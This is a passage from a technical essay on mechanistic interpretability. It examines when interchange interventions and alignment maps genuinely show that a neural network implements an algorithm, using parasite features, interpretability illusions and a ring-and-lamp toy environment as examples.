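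The spacing of the activations suggests that this function was hard to learn because the network had nearly merged inputs that differ only in details no longer needed, and φ had to separate them again. In the third layer, the closest pair of inputs with different equalities was about 45 times as far apart as the closest pair with the same equalities. If a network nearly merges histories that lead to the same environment state, false alignments might be similarly hard to learn, although a larger reversible network φ might still learn them.

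### Whether a fixed map or a long rollout helps

The theorem covers only algorithms without cycles. An environment unrolled for a fixed number of steps has no cycles, so the theorem applies if the network has enough layers, receives all the actions at the start, and meets the assumptions for the full list of readings. A longer rollout is then just a larger algorithm. φ can differ from layer to layer, and it acts on a whole layer, including the activations for later actions, so it can compute all the later readings in advance.

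An alignment map φ has less freedom in a recurrent network. Suppose φ is the same at every step, acts only on the current state, and is used only once, for the swap. After the swap, the network runs by itself as new actions arrive. The published theorem doesn't cover this case, and the damaged five-unit network, whose robot gets stuck in cell 2, shows that the construction can fail.

In that network, "move" always leaves x0 at 0, whatever values we wrote into the units beforehand, so a toggle right after a move never changes the lamp. On the real ring, "move, toggle" does change the lamp if the robot starts in cell 2. If we score the lamp both right after the swap and after these two actions, no φ can make a swap into cell 2 succeed. If we score only the last reading, a φ that sets the lamp to its final value from the start can still pass. A rollout therefore helps only if we score every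 reading.

Such a test replaces the third assumption with a much stronger one. For every environment state, the network must have a state from which all later readings are correct, whatever actions follow. With two actions, there are 1,024 possible ten-step action sequences, and φ must map each environment state to one set of activations that works for all of them. A random network seems unlikely to contain such states for long rollouts. But this is only a plausibility argument, and a large random network might contain states that work for a few steps.

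A network that predicts its environment perfectly does contain suitable states, but the test of separate variables can become empty again for it. A short proof shows this for a simple case. Suppose one unit of a network stores the ring's state as a number from 1 to 6, with the numbers assigned in any order, and a second unit stays at 0. The network looks up the next number in a table, and φ translates each number into the matching cell and lamp.

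Swapping the cell alone gives one of the six combinations of cell and lamp, and φ⁻¹ maps it to the matching number. The whole-state square commutes, so the network then continues exactly as the ring does. Every swap succeeds with one fixed φ and for rollouts of any length, even though the network never stores the cell separately. The same proof works for any environment with several variables if τ is one-to-one and every combination of their values is a state the network can reach.

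A fixed map and a fully scored rollout can therefore reveal that a network gets the dynamics wrong, but they can't show that a network with the right dynamics represents position and lamp separately. This is why Chalmers required each component to occupy its own region of the system.

If a network merged histories exactly, that would also limit what φ can do, because it violates the second assumption. In the undamaged five-unit network, six moves and six toggles both lead back to the starting state. No φ can distinguish the two histories afterwards, so an algorithm that stores the number of moves can't be an abstraction of this network. Trained networks may merge histories only approximately, as the taxi network did, and the remaining differences can be enough for φ to distinguish them.

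### Does everything compute everything?

Long before researchers ran interchange interventions on neural networks, philosophers had a similar dispute over Putnam's claim that a rock implements every finite automaton that takes no inputs. Searle likewise argued that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar. In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Bishop defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a finite period every open system implements the sequence of states an automaton passes through on one run.

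Interchange interventions test what would have happened if a variable had been different, so they seem to meet Chalmers's demand for the right transitions under conditions that did not occur. The theorem shows that this is not enough if φ is unrestricted. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir worries that, on Chalmers's account, one system may implement several automata at once. The networks with two rival algorithms illustrate this worry.

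Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem but defend causal abstraction in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. If the class contains all invertible maps, they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm, because φ gives perfect control over the network's behaviour under each intervention. They compare the theorem with internal model principles, under which successful behaviour also implies that some internal structure exists, with no restriction on the map that reveals it.

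In their view, such an implementation may still explain very little. People who explain a system usually want to predict what it will do on new inputs or after further training, and a map built from the known answers doesn't help with that. For example, a child might be able to tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers agree. If the child uses a general algorithm for comparing pairs, the algorithm should also work when arrows replace the faces.

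This defence makes "implements" a very weak claim. If almost any network can implement almost any algorithm, then anyone who claims that a network implements its environment's dynamics needs to state which maps were allowed. The control that Geiger, Harding and Icard describe is also less impressive when φ contains the answers, as it did for the lookup network.

### Ways to make the test informative again

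One remedy is to test φ on inputs unlike those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. Their main language-model experiments tested φ on new sentences that reused names from training. When they trained and tested φ on different names, even a complicated φ failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, a non-linear φ still scored perfectly and a linear one reasonably well.

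New inputs therefore make a difference only if they involve cases that researchers held out while fitting φ. For an environment model, these could be some of the states, or some combinations of states and actions. A φ that only lists answers would have none for the held-out cases, but a flexible map could still learn the environment's rules from the remaining cases and apply them correctly.

A second remedy is to compare each score with that of a random network, using the same φ and data. With an eight-layer φ and the original sentences, the random network already scores nearly perfectly, so φ fails this comparison. With separate names, the comparison clearly distinguishes the trained network from the random one. The random network's score is not always a lower bound, though, since the small Pythia models scored worse after training than before.

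A third way to restrict the map is to penalize its complexity. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a forum post, observes that by Putnam's logic a list of consecutive integers could implement any Turing machine, with the integer N standing for step N. The map then only lists the steps of the computation. For the lookup network, φ had to contain 30 answers, while a rotation of two units requires a single angle.

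It is hard to decide how accurate a map must be to justify its complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes, and proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, plotting accuracy against complexity, or measuring how short a code for the labels becomes once the activations are known. Sutter and colleagues point out that they never agreed on an answer. The Pythia results at least show why a whole curve of accuracy against complexity is more useful than one score, since training hardly changes the score under the eight-layer map but changes it a lot under the simpler maps.

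*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its consistency measure can't rule out a map made complicated enough to pass. It lists three partial safeguards: giving each high-level variable a separate group of low-level variables, penalising maps that hide causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. The third can't help by itself against an unrestricted φ, because the theorem already allows swaps of several variables.

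The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps. One argument for this is that later parts of a network can easily use information stored in a linear form. In the experiments, linear maps separated the trained algorithm from its rival, and on the largest Pythia model their scores tracked the model's accuracy more closely than the scores of non-linear maps did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify the intuition formally. A linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so the map itself may have contributed part of the solution.

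Restricting the map to linear functions can also hide real structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as a magnitude, so a linear map can't give each place its own coordinates. A low score under a linear map may therefore mean that the network stores the variable in another form. A high score isn't conclusive either. *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the proposed variable, and that more flexible maps make this more likely.

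## What stays undetermined when the map is linear

A linear alignment map can't store a long list of answers, so it can't pass a test by looking them up, as an unrestricted map can. It can still pass for the wrong reason, by reading from one direction in the network's activations and writing to another.

### Reading in one direction and writing in another

Suppose we swap a single coordinate of a linear map between two runs. The swap then has the form

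h_new = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w.

An interchange intervention on one coordinate of the map measures how much the source and base activations differ along a direction r, then moves the base activations by that amount along a direction w. If the map is a rotation, r and w are the same. For other invertible linear maps, they only have to satisfy r · w = 1, so they can be almost perpendicular.

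*Parasite Features* uses a deliberately absurd grammar rule, which no competent language model follows, to demonstrate the problem. Under this rule, a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, so "The woman next to the counter" should continue with "are".

Imagine a network with only two activations, (d, s). The number d records gender, 1 for feminine and −1 for masculine, but the network never uses it. It uses s to choose the verb, which is plural if s is above 0.5 and singular if s is below −0.5. Every sentence is about one person, so s is always −1. Now let r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1):

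- **"Woman" into "man".** The base is (−1, −1) and the source is (1, −1). They differ by 2 along r, so the swap gives (−1, −1) + 2(1, 1) = (1, 1), and the verb becomes plural.
- **"Man" into "woman".** The swap gives (1, −1) − 2(1, 1) = (−1, −3), and the verb is singular.

The absurd rule predicts both results. *Parasite Features* calls d a discriminative direction, because it separates the inputs, and s a steering direction, because it controls the output. A parasite feature is a variable that an alignment map creates by joining a discriminative direction and a steering direction that the network doesn't connect.

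The paper proves that an invertible linear map can join any two such directions, as long as they don't lie on one line and

gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2 δ_disc).

Along the discriminative direction, each class lies more than δ_disc from zero, and members of one class differ by at most "spread". Along the steering direction, the output is certain beyond ±δ_steer. Ordinary activations reach at most "max" in that direction, and none comes closer than "gap" to either threshold. The right-hand side is the amplification needed to push every base across the threshold when the source belongs to the other class. The left-hand side is the amplification above which swaps within one class might also change the output. In the example the classes have no spread, so any amplification above 0.75 works, and we used 1.

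The theorem is stated for every pair of inputs, but for swaps within a class, the proof shows only that the output doesn't change. That is enough if the network already gives the algorithm's answer, but in the grammar example it doesn't. If we swap one woman's sentence into another's, the rule predicts "are" and the network still outputs "is". The result therefore holds only for swaps between classes when the network doesn't perform the task.

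A rotation can't amplify anything, so in the example, swapping along the diagonal between d and s raises s only from −1 to 0, which is short of the threshold. If d were 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1, the same swap would raise s to 2 and the verb would change. A second theorem in *Parasite Features* shows that rotations can also produce parasite features, but only when the classes are this far apart.

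### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

The researchers tested the absurd rule on Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters. Their map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotated all the activations, then applied a linear map to the first two coordinates. The researchers swapped the first of these coordinates. They trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 new pairs. In many layers, the swap strongly affected the verb's number, more than it did with a rotation alone.

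In another model, Qwen2-1.5b, the best swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with 8 for the best rotation. In GPT2-medium, a plain rotation multiplied the odds by about 13 and did as well as the more flexible map. Allowing only rotations therefore doesn't guarantee that parasite features are avoided.

The rule about gender is implausible, but a second experiment tested a plausible algorithm. Llama-3.1-8B solves more than 99% of two-digit additions. It might use the method taught in school, with a variable that records whether to carry a one to the tens column. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry, but 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If the model uses this method, replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change its answer from 91 to 81.

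Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable with rotations. With the slightly more flexible map, at least 96.6% of the swaps at layer 20 gave the predicted answer. Two checks suggest that the variable is a parasite, although this result would count as a success by the usual standard.

The first check was ablation, which means removing part of the activations. When the researchers removed the plane formed by the map's first two coordinates, the model's accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left accuracy at 99.12% on average. If the model had to read the carry from the map's plane, removing that plane should have caused many more errors.

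For the other check, the researchers trained maps to change the answer by each number from 1 to 9, instead of 10, whenever the carry changed. Every number worked at least 96.6% of the time. No method of addition has a carry that changes the sum by 7, so the success with 10 is weak evidence that the model carries a one.

A network might normally use a plane and still manage without it after ablation, because later layers can sometimes make up for the missing information. Ablation also can't be used to check the rule about gender, since the model doesn't follow that rule. And even if this carry is a parasite, the model may store a real carry elsewhere or in a non-linear form.

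Testing on new words doesn't reveal a parasite feature either. In another experiment, the researchers used the topic of a review, food or entertainment, to control whether Llama judged it positive or negative. They trained the map on words such as "movie", "meal" and "excellent" and tested it on others such as "concert", "breakfast" and "impressive". For pairs with different topics, the swap still multiplied the odds of the intended judgement by about 37. The map generalised because the model distinguishes the two topics and has a direction that controls its judgement, so the map's only error is connecting the topics to that direction.

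### A picture of the plane

The researchers also mapped the output across the plane. For each point, they moved a random test prompt's activations to that point without changing the other coordinates, then recorded the output. The diagram simplifies the results and rotates them so that the classes lie side by side. The letters o and x mark the positions of the two classes of ordinary prompts.

```
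   Number of subject and verb          Carry

   singular  │  plural                    answer + 10
             │                         ─────────────────
    o  o     │    x  x                  o  o       x  x
     o  o    │   x  x                    o  o     x  x
             │                         ─────────────────
             │                            answer − 10
```

On the left, prompts with singular subjects lie where the model outputs singular verbs, and prompts with plural subjects lie where it outputs plural ones. The same direction separates the two classes of prompt and controls the output. On the right, both classes lie in a region where the output doesn't change, so moving from one class towards the other has no effect on it. The output changes along a different direction, which doesn't separate the classes.

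*Parasite Features* treats the right angle between the two directions as a sign of a parasite. The regions that the prompts lie in are better evidence, because an invertible linear map can change the angles in the plane but can't move a prompt out of its region.

However, the picture shows only a single plane, not how its directions interact in later layers. The paper also doesn't strictly define "causally unrelated". It suggests two sufficient conditions: the two features are unrelated in the training data, or moving along the discriminative direction never shifts the boundary that controls the output. A carry and a tens digit are clearly related in the data, so the first condition fails and the conclusion about the carry depends on the experiments.

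A rollout is a harder test for a model of an environment. Suppose a network for the ring and lamp has a direction that affects only the next lamp reading. A map could combine this direction with one that records the robot's cell, and the swap might then pass if we read the lamp only once. After further moves and toggles, the readings would be wrong because the swap didn't change the record of position that the network uses.

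Some false accounts also pass every rollout. If the five-unit network had three more units that copied the position units and affected nothing, a linear map could read the robot's cell from the copies and write it to both the copies and the originals. Every swap would then produce a state that the network also reaches by itself, so every rollout would succeed even though the network never uses the copies. Ablation would reveal the mistake, because removing the copies would change none of the network's predictions.

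### The dispute over disconnected directions

Researchers had already argued about swaps that read from parts of a network with no effect on its output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that turns a number x into three activations, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and outputs 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. They call h1 disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it, and h2 dormant, because it could change the output but is always zero in ordinary runs.

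With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the runs differ by 4 in h1, so a swap along the diagonal between h1 and h2 adds 2 to each. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. Swapping h3 would also give 5, but the diagonal swap changes the output through h2, which plays no part in ordinary runs.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They looked for it in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the task of choosing between two names. Earlier work had found that the model does this with attention heads, which move information between tokens. Heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the order of the names, and later heads use it. The MLP in layer 8, which processes each token separately, seemed to contribute very little.

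Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction inside this MLP for the order of the names, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

| What they swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
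|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that can't influence the output by itself. At least 2,304 dimensions of the MLP's hidden activity have no effect on anything later, because it has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the three main name-copying heads don't read it. Overfitting can't explain the result, since the test sentences used new names, objects and templates. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

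In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that ordinary activations also vary along disconnected directions, so a direction that describes a variable well will often have a disconnected part. To show this, they apply the test to h3 in the small network, which everyone accepts as the genuine direction. They calculate that only 20% of the effect remains once they remove the disconnected part.

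That figure is misleading because their calculation also shortens the direction. If we replace the full value along the part that remains, as Makelov and colleagues do in their definition of a swap, the activations become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the whole effect remains. But the suspicious diagonal also passes. The network has a single output, so all directions that affect the output reduce to the same direction once we remove their disconnected parts. The test therefore can't distinguish genuine directions from suspicious ones in this network, though it can in an MLP with 768 outputs.

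The broader objection still holds, and Makelov and colleagues concede much of it for the small network. They note that rotating its three activations makes the diagonal an ordinary unit that carries the number, while the other two form a pair, one disconnected and one dormant. The weights and activations alone don't determine which description is right.

The two sides also disagree about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues point out that swapping the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, and they conclude that DAS found nothing there. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, and that three components with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer. Both groups find the order of the names in the residual stream after layer 8, where Wu and colleagues' swaps changed about 70% of answers. The strongest evidence that the MLP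 result is spurious is that swapping one direction had a much larger effect than swapping the whole MLP.

In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues' criticism is convincing here because the direction may fit an algorithm that always returns the source's answer, and only tests on other facts could rule this out.

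Removing the disconnected part is a useful check for swaps inside an MLP, but it doesn't catch every parasite feature, because the feature's discriminative direction may be one that the network uses for other purposes. For example, a model needs a subject's gender to predict "he" or "she", but not to predict a verb.

### Swaps that leave the normal range

The swap along the diagonal gives h2 a value it never has in an ordinary run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that this is hard to avoid. Suppose a network's activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside. With enough swaps, the same happens for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate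 axes.

Three common methods, including Boundless DAS, showed the same effect in tests. Their edited activations differed more from the natural ones than two natural samples differed from each other.

Pushing activations outside their normal range is harmless if the change doesn't affect the rest of the network, as with an unusual value of unit c in the five-unit network. It is dangerous if the new activations produce the expected output through a path that ordinary runs don't use, or if they change behaviour that the test doesn't measure. The paper stresses that whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being tested. A change that later layers cancel before it reaches the output doesn't affect claims about the output, but it may invalidate claims about the layers in between.

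We can see an unmeasured change in the five-unit network. Let the base have the robot in cell 1 and the source have it in cell 0, and swap only x0. The position units become (1, 1, 0), which marks two cells. The robot should now be in cell 0:

| Actions after the swap | Predicted lamp | Network's lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Toggle | flips | flips |
| Move, toggle | unchanged | unchanged |
| Move, move, toggle | unchanged | flips |

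This swap would pass the first two tests but fail the last, because by then the extra 1 has moved round to x0. A range check would have rejected the swap at once, without a rollout.

In a language model with seven billion parameters, penalising unnatural activations while training the map brought swapped activations closer to the normal range without lowering accuracy. In small synthetic tasks, applying the penalty only to directions with causal effects also improved results on swaps unlike those in training.

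But activations can look natural and still be wrong for the input. If a parasite feature moves the activations for a sentence about one woman to where those for sentences about several women normally lie, a range check may not flag them. The swap with the copied position units also passes this check, because it always ends in an ordinary state.

### Several algorithms for one network

Even when every swap succeeds, more than one algorithm may fit the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on Boolean functions, such as AND and OR, and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits (parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own) could account for the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal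 tests for the same network, and one algorithm could match the network in different places. They checked every candidate, so the ambiguity doesn't come from an incomplete search.

A narrow set of test inputs is one cause. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs that are always equal. The output depends on only one of them, but an abstraction in which it depends on the other still passes every permitted test. That abstraction fails once the inputs are allowed to differ. A commenter suggests adding the condition "the inputs are equal" to the explanation. The post's author accepts that this would make the predictions correct, but not that it would describe the mechanism correctly.

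The ring has a similar problem. If the robot starts in cell 0 and every action in the tests is "move", its position equals the number of steps so far, modulo 3. Swaps between such runs cannot show whether a network tracks the position or counts steps. A toggle distinguishes the two because it adds a step without moving the robot. Testing a map on a held-out kind of action, such as the toggle, rules out some alternative algorithms, but others may still match the right algorithm on every test.

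Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They create variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour, then measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. If two networks share an algorithm, a network should be no more similar to its own variants than to the other network.

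To check the method, Sun and Toneva built networks by hand that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted its elements. On a scale from 0 to 1, networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. For environment models, we could similarly compare a trained network with networks built to use known algorithms. But the comparison depends on identifying the irrelevant components correctly, and Sun and Toneva call alignment with an algorithm necessary but not sufficient.

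### The same states, divided differently

So far we have taken the high-level variables for granted. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, ask how much we can change a network's coordinates without disturbing them. They start with coordinates in fixed blocks, one block for each high-level variable. Their theorem states that an invertible change of coordinates T preserves every constructive abstraction built on these blocks exactly when

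T = σ ∘ D.

D changes coordinates only within blocks, and σ rearranges the coordinates, with each variable following its block to the new positions.

The simple half of the proof is that if T has this form, we can undo the changes within each block and then compute the variable as before. For the other half, Zaghw and colleagues consider the abstraction that keeps the full value of every block. If it survives T, each original block must be computable from its own separate group of new coordinates. Since T is invertible, it loses no information, so it can only have changed coordinates within blocks and rearranged the blocks.

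Their example of a change that fails uses two bits, X1 and X2, each of which is its own block. The new coordinates are Y1 = X1 XOR X2 and Y2 = X2, where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. Setting X1 to 0 in the new coordinates requires copying the current value of Y2 into Y1, whereas an ordinary intervention writes a fixed value. We also need both Y1 and Y2 to compute X1. The transformation is still exact if we translate the interventions this way, but it is no longer constructive.

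The theorem guarantees that a change that mixes blocks breaks at least one abstraction, but a particular abstraction can survive it. For example, suppose four bits are split into two blocks, with X1 XOR X2 as one high-level variable and X3 XOR X4 as the other. If we replace X1 with X1 XOR X3 and X2 with X2 XOR X3, then X3 appears twice in the first variable and cancels out.

Zaghw and colleagues also tried to transfer edits between small networks trained separately on the same artificial data. Of ten networks, four reconstructed the data well enough. After the researchers matched the blocks, edits designed for a reference network worked in all four, with errors of at most 1.2% of the data's variance. This suggests treating whole blocks as the units of intervention. But the theorem assumes the blocks are given and provides no method for choosing them.

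The ring with the lamp shows why the choice matters. Keep the position p, but replace the lamp's state l with

l′ = l XOR [p = 0],

where [p = 0] is 1 in cell 0 and 0 elsewhere. This new variable has a simple meaning, because it is what the lamp would show after a toggle. The rules become:

| | Using p and l | Using p and l′ |
|---|---|---|
| Move | p becomes p+1 mod 3 | p becomes p+1 mod 3, and l′ flips if p was 0 or 2 |
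| Toggle | l flips if p = 0 | l′ flips if p = 0 |
| Lamp reading | l | l′ XOR [p = 0] |

Both descriptions have the same six states, with the same transitions and lamp readings. Correct behaviour determines which of the six states a network is in, but not how to divide that state into variables.

The two descriptions give different predictions when we change only the position. Suppose the robot is in cell 1 with the lamp off, so l and l′ are both 0, and we swap in cell 0. The lamp stays off if we hold l fixed but turns on if we hold l′ fixed. The predictions are opposite for 16 of the 36 pairs of base and source, and in those pairs they are also opposite for every later lamp reading.

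The five-unit network stores l in unit y, so swapping its position units succeeds for all 36 pairs if we use l, but for only 20 if we use l′. We could build a second network that stores l′ in unit y and combines it with x0 to produce the lamp reading. It would make the same predictions after any series of actions, but the swap would succeed for all 36 pairs with l′ and only 20 with l. We can therefore distinguish the two networks by swapping the position alone, but not by comparing rollouts after swapping the whole state, provided that we keep the units as coordinates.

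If an alignment map replaced y with y XOR x0 before the swap, the description with l′ would succeed for all 36 pairs in the original network. Zaghw and colleagues' example uses the same kind of mixing. A linear map can't do this because XOR isn't linear.

There are 60 ways to divide six states into a three-valued variable and a two-valued one, not counting changes of label. If a linear swap of the two-valued variable always produces one of the network's ordinary states, then changing that variable must add the same amounts to the activations whatever the other variable's value. In the five-unit network, turning the lamp on always adds 1 to y. Changing l′ from 0 to 1 fails the condition because it adds 1 to y in cells 1 and 2 but subtracts 1 in cell 0. If we ignore unit c, the division into position and lamp is the only one of the 60 that meets the condition.

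A linear map and a range check therefore settle the question for this network, but they don't always produce an answer. In a network with six units, one for each state, none of the 60 divisions would meet the condition, even if the network predicted the lamp perfectly.

With continuous quantities, requiring the map to be linear can leave the choice of variables completely open. Suppose a network stores the horizontal positions a and b of two discs along two separate directions. It then also stores their midpoint, (a + b)/2, and their separation, b − a, linearly. One map lets us move one disc without moving the other, while another lets us move the midpoint and keep the separation fixed, which shifts both discs together. As long as the discs don't overlap or leave the arena, both kinds of swap can produce ordinary states and pass every rollout.

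Ablation doesn't distinguish the two pairs of variables either, because both occupy the same plane in the activations. We would have to look at how the network computes its next state, as mechanism-level abstraction requires. Even this might not favour one pair, since a wall bounce depends on the position of one disc, while a collision depends on the separation between the two.
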